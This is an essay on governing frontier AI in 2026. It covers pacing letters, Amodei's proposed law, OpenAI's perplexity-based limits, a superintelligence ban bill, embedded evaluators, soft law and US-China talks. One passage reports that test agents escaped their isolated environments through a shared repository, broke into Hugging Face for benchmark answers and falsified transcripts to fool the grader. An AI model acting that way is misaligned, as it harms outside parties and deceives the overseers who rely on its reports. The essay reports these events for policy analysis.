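Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the same tools help defenders find their own weak points. They expect defenders to benefit from AI at least as much as attackers. This may be true for the large companies that write software. But a fix protects only the computers it is installed on, so a defense has to spread through the whole economy, while an attack needs only one person with a capable model. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock up computers around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service, because their owners had not installed the fix. Slow diffusion gives governments more time to deal with lost jobs, but it gives them less protection against attacks like this one.

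## Proposals to match AI progress with the capacity to govern it

Many people don't want to rely on slow adoption to close the gap between AI progress and the capacity to govern it. Some would slow the technology down. Others would help governments learn and decide faster, partly by having them use AI. A third group accepts the gap and wants society to cope better with the harm. Almost all of these plans depend on what rival countries do.

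### Slowing the technology

#### The employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, its agents communicated through a software repository that their isolated test environments shared. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the benchmark. They then altered the transcripts of their work to fool the automated grader.

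Days after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They believe no company or country can easily slow down alone, because competitors will keep going. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it.

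The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this limited request is why so many people signed (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi), since people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it. The limited request also makes the letter easy to endorse without doing anything.

#### Amodei's two essays

Amodei saw little point in slowing AI down when others proposed it in 2023. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) summarizes his essay of September 12, 2026, in which he changed his mind for much the same reason that he now wants binding rules. He thought an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, might be able to take over much of the internet.

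His second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, release or internal use.
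- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no numbers.

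Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei admits is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced this. Investors apparently did not see the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading proves little.

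A little arithmetic shows what the waiting period could do. Suppose a company needs $T$ days to build each generation of models and must then wait $W$ days before using it to build the next. It can complete at most

$$\frac{365}{T+W}$$

generations a year.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
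| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

If a generation takes about four months, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations per year by less than half, and the real effect would be smaller because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If AI built a generation in a week, the same wait would cut the number from 52 to about four. The wait would therefore slow progress only a little now but a great deal if research became automatic, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. It does not limit how much better each generation is. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable".

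#### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI's leaders published their own plan hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers would raise as safeguards improve. They want to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word or piece of a word that actually came next, and there are $n$ of them, then

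$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted better would score lower. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But later training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text, so perplexity has the same weakness as the training-compute thresholds in current law. That may be why OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. OpenAI's proposal gives governments no specific role, so nobody could compel a company to join.

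#### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats won the November midterms, but a new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

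The bill's hardest problem is defining what it bans. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Today's models arguably do so already in written exams, though not in messy office work. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. The first definition might ban products that millions of people use, while the second might allow a dangerous system that is mediocre at most things. The bill partly covers that case by also banning any AI capable of disempowering humanity, but a regulator would have to detect that capability before the AI used it.

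#### China, capture and half measures

Trump answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of it, which seems acceptable. The extra year or two he hoped for in September is longer than the whole lead, so he would need China to slow down too, or export controls on chips to hold it back. He favors both, but the controls make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development.

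David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, calls the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argues in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) that big companies can afford the fixed cost of audits but start-ups can't. A $5 million audit would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. But Amodei would exempt small companies, and the same audit would cost 1 percent of revenue for a company at New York's threshold of $500 million. The objection is stronger against rules that apply above a certain level of capability, because small companies will eventually reach today's frontier.

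Sacks also asked why the two leading companies need permission to slow down. In a post printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them to go ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down for a few weeks, which partly supports his point, but neither has done so for a year. OpenAI complains that it can't tell whether its rivals follow similar standards. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

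Safety advocates think the pacing plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), says nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports his claim, since a company that built each generation in a week would still produce them faster with a 90-day wait than a company that takes four months does now without one. A longer wait would address his objection, and the agency in Amodei's plan could impose one.

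Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic means it. He says its lobbyists promoted a draft bill in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. The company can settle the question by supporting a strong bill in the next Congress.

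### Speeding up government

#### Testing before release

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The government could block risky models. Senate negotiators from both parties have been working on a similar power, which companies could challenge in federal court, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

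Such a system could reduce the delay in regulation, because Congress would write one general law and the agency would update its tests as models changed, without new legislation. But the agency would need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar plan from OpenAI for working out the override of state laws much more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would do the testing.

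Sacks, in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), expects models to wait for approval like drivers at an American motor vehicle office while China moves ahead. Approval requirements can end up protecting established companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. But that board regulated competition, while a different agency certified aircraft as safe, and flying became far safer under that agency. An AI agency modeled on the safety agency should have no say over prices, markets or the number of companies.

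#### Evaluators inside the companies

A government with few specialists can also rely on outsiders who already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

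Bank examiners, to whom METR's staff have been compared, keep most of their findings from the public, but they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. METR's staff have no such power, so their influence depends mostly on publication, which Anthropic's cuts to their first big assessment have already weakened. A law could give a government body access to the uncut version.

Another worry is whether evaluators are independent of the companies they evaluate. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine adds that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its connections are, and it publicly contradicted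 Anthropic's risk report. The payment to Accenture looks more troubling, since an evaluator with that much to lose has a strong reason to soften its criticism.

Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that he doesn't see how anyone could draft a requirement for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it actually uses.

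#### Soft law

Gary Marchant proposes to address slow lawmaking with soft law, meaning standards, codes and promises that governments can't enforce directly. Companies and professional bodies can write and revise these in months. The White House accord and OpenAI's plan for common limits are both soft law. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on the labs to add another example, a jointly negotiated pacing agreement that outsiders can verify, because AI may move faster than governments can.

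*A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021) collected 634 such programs, fewer than a third of which mentioned any way to put them into practice or enforce them. Marchant has suggested indirect enforcement, in which insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a standard, governments can refuse to buy from them, and American regulators can treat broken public promises as deception. These methods work on companies with customers and reputations to protect. But Amodei argues for binding rules because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger everyone.

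#### Who restrains the regulator?

A stronger regulator also needs limits on its power. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei's November essay discusses aligning AI for pages but never discusses aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Two events in 2026 give some support to his complaint.

The first was a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that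 might sabotage American systems. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain-risk designation while the case over it continued.

The department had a serious argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies fight, since the public can't vote out a chief executive. But it already had the ordinary remedy of canceling the contract and buying from a competitor. Officials who use a sabotage law in a contract dispute might also misuse a power to block models, and a company that needed their approval for every release would find it harder to refuse them.

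In the second event, on June 12, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two strongest models on national security grounds. Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no detailed explanation. It couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut out everyone. The case shows how quickly a government can act under its existing powers. The decision may have been justified, but users had no way to judge.

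Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Madison rejected this reliance on good character. His approach would suggest limiting an AI regulator by separating it from the departments that buy AI, requiring it to publish the grounds on which it can block a model, and giving companies a fast appeal to a court. The Senate negotiators' plan includes the fast appeal.

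### Making society more resilient

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose both licensing and restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and training a model of any given quality keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that the limits would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one would affect millions of users at once, and would concentrate power to prevent a loss of control that might never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments need better grounds than speculative probabilities to take drastic measures when experts disagree deeply about a danger.

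They would rather strengthen the defenses that protect people when a model is misused. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so blocking it does little, while email filters and better login systems stop attacks whoever wrote them. They also favor protection for whistleblowers, reporting of incidents and research that reduces uncertainty. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be far more dangerous than they expect.

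Resilience takes time, however. In 2016 the US standards agency began looking for encryption that future quantum computers could not break, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, as Ya Libnan reports. The attack needs too much computing to be practical. Cryptographers responded by forming an emergency review group, the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor would hope for. If the attack had been practical, replacing the standards would have taken years.

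Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is weakest against a first disaster that is too large to learn from. Defenders improve by repairing what has failed, so most failures must be survivable. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, too, waiting is valuable because harm can be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause such harm without warning, and their disagreement with Amodei is mostly about this question of fact.

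### Using AI to govern

AI could also raise political capacity directly. Several experiments have tested this, and they support a modest version of the hope.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters before learning that a councilman had used ChatGPT to write it. AI can draft a simple law, but drafting is rarely the main cause of delay in legislatures. Reading public comments takes more time. In 2025 the British government tested its own AI tool, Consult, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. Outside tests would be useful because the government was evaluating its own tool.

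Disagreement is a harder problem. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could help small groups in Britain agree on political questions. Each member wrote down an opinion. The model drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one likely to rank highest overall. The members criticized it, and the model revised it. Members slightly preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, choosing them 56 percent of the time. The groups also moved closer to a common position, which did not happen when members only exchanged opinions. The system did not check facts, and the members had no money or power at stake.

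The evidence is strongest for inspection. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US workplace safety program that had chosen some of its inspections at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They calculated from past data that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many if machine learning had chosen the workplaces. But results in practice can be worse. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which a city inspections department received algorithms that predicted violations well. Inspectors often overrode the recommendations, and their decisions did not improve.

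These tools help governments gather information and enforce rules, and perhaps make decisions. None of them restrains a government, which could just as easily use the program that finds dangerous factories to choose which newspapers to audit.

### Coordinating between states

Amodei ranks the international agreements he wants by difficulty, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. This order fits governments' incentives, because a government gives up almost nothing by refusing to help terrorists but a great deal by slowing its own best models.

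The United States and China have barely reached the first step. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) noted that no written statement included this. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The incident channel, which requires neither side to slow down, may turn out to be the most useful result so far, as the direct line between Washington and Moscow was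 after the Cuban missile crisis.

On November 30 British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Governments would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the principle that humans must stay in control. The proposal has an advantage over any club of democracies because the G20 includes both the United States and China, but the G20 has no power to enforce anything.

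Earlier declarations justify some doubt about the compact. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. Two summits later, in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign that summit's declaration. The vaguest parts of the compact will be the easiest to agree on. Disclosing incidents would be the most valuable part, because countries could begin at once and later negotiators could use the information.

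### The five conditions applied to AI

Rules caught up with boilers, CFCs and the spread of nuclear weapons when most of five conditions held, and AI meets some of them.

The break-ins of 2026 frightened the public and the companies, but they killed nobody. Like early riverboat accidents, they were small enough to learn from. A large AI disaster might be more like nuclear war, and nobody knows whether smaller accidents would come first.

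Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, and only a few other companies come close. But any given level of AI gets cheaper to reach, while uranium remains hard to enrich. According to Townhall's article, Meta's downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rule covering only frontier models would therefore apply to few companies, while a rule covering all models above a fixed level of danger would apply to more companies every year.

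*Verifiable compliance.* AI is in the worst position here. Boiler inspectors had a test that a weak boiler would fail, but testing an AI model shows some of what it can do and can't prove what it can't do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, in the essay that Common Dreams cites, that judging models case by case will therefore give dangerous development a "stamp of approval". Between countries, the best hope is to count chips, since very few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centers are hard to hide. But the same data center can answer customers' questions or train a new model, and an inspector outside couldn't tell which. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel found the same problem with uranium plants in 1946.

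Most businesses could manage for a few years with the AI models they already have, which lowers the economic cost of slowing AI development, but armies and intelligence agencies have no substitute for being ahead of their rivals.

Sacks may well be right that Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from rules that bind their competitors. Boat owners and DuPont supported regulation for similar reasons, and their support helped it work. A company that stands to gain from regulation can be a useful ally as long as someone else writes the test and pays the inspector.

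The answers differ so much between settings that AI needs more than one comparison:

| | American frontier companies | United States and China | Models anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Minor so far | Minor so far | Hard to trace |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unlimited users |
| Verifiable | Partly, by evaluators inside | Not yet | Only before release |
| Substitutes | Existing models | None for military advantage | Models that companies host |
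| Someone gains | The leading companies | Disputed | Makers of closed models |
| Closest past case | Boilers, 1838 to 1852 | Nuclear weapons in 1946 | None |

Regulation of American AI companies today is roughly where steamboat regulation was after the first boiler law. Rules exist, but inspectors work partly at the companies' invitation, the companies sometimes pay for the inspections, and there is no test that a dangerous model would reliably fail. The law of 1852 fixed both problems for steamboats, which suggests what to do about AI. But Congress could draw on the Franklin Institute's experiments, and nobody has yet done the equivalent work for AI.

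If we take Trump's remark about winning literally, he and Xi would each gain more from cheating on an agreement than they would lose from any penalty, as Stalin probably would have in 1946. Nuclear rivals later agreed to narrower limits that both sides could verify, such as the ban on atmospheric tests.

Earlier technologies are no guide to governing downloadable AI models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A government could order a steamboat's boiler out of service, and it can take back uranium. Rules for downloadable models have to work before release, but the companies that release the best ones are Chinese, so American or European law can't reach most of them in time.
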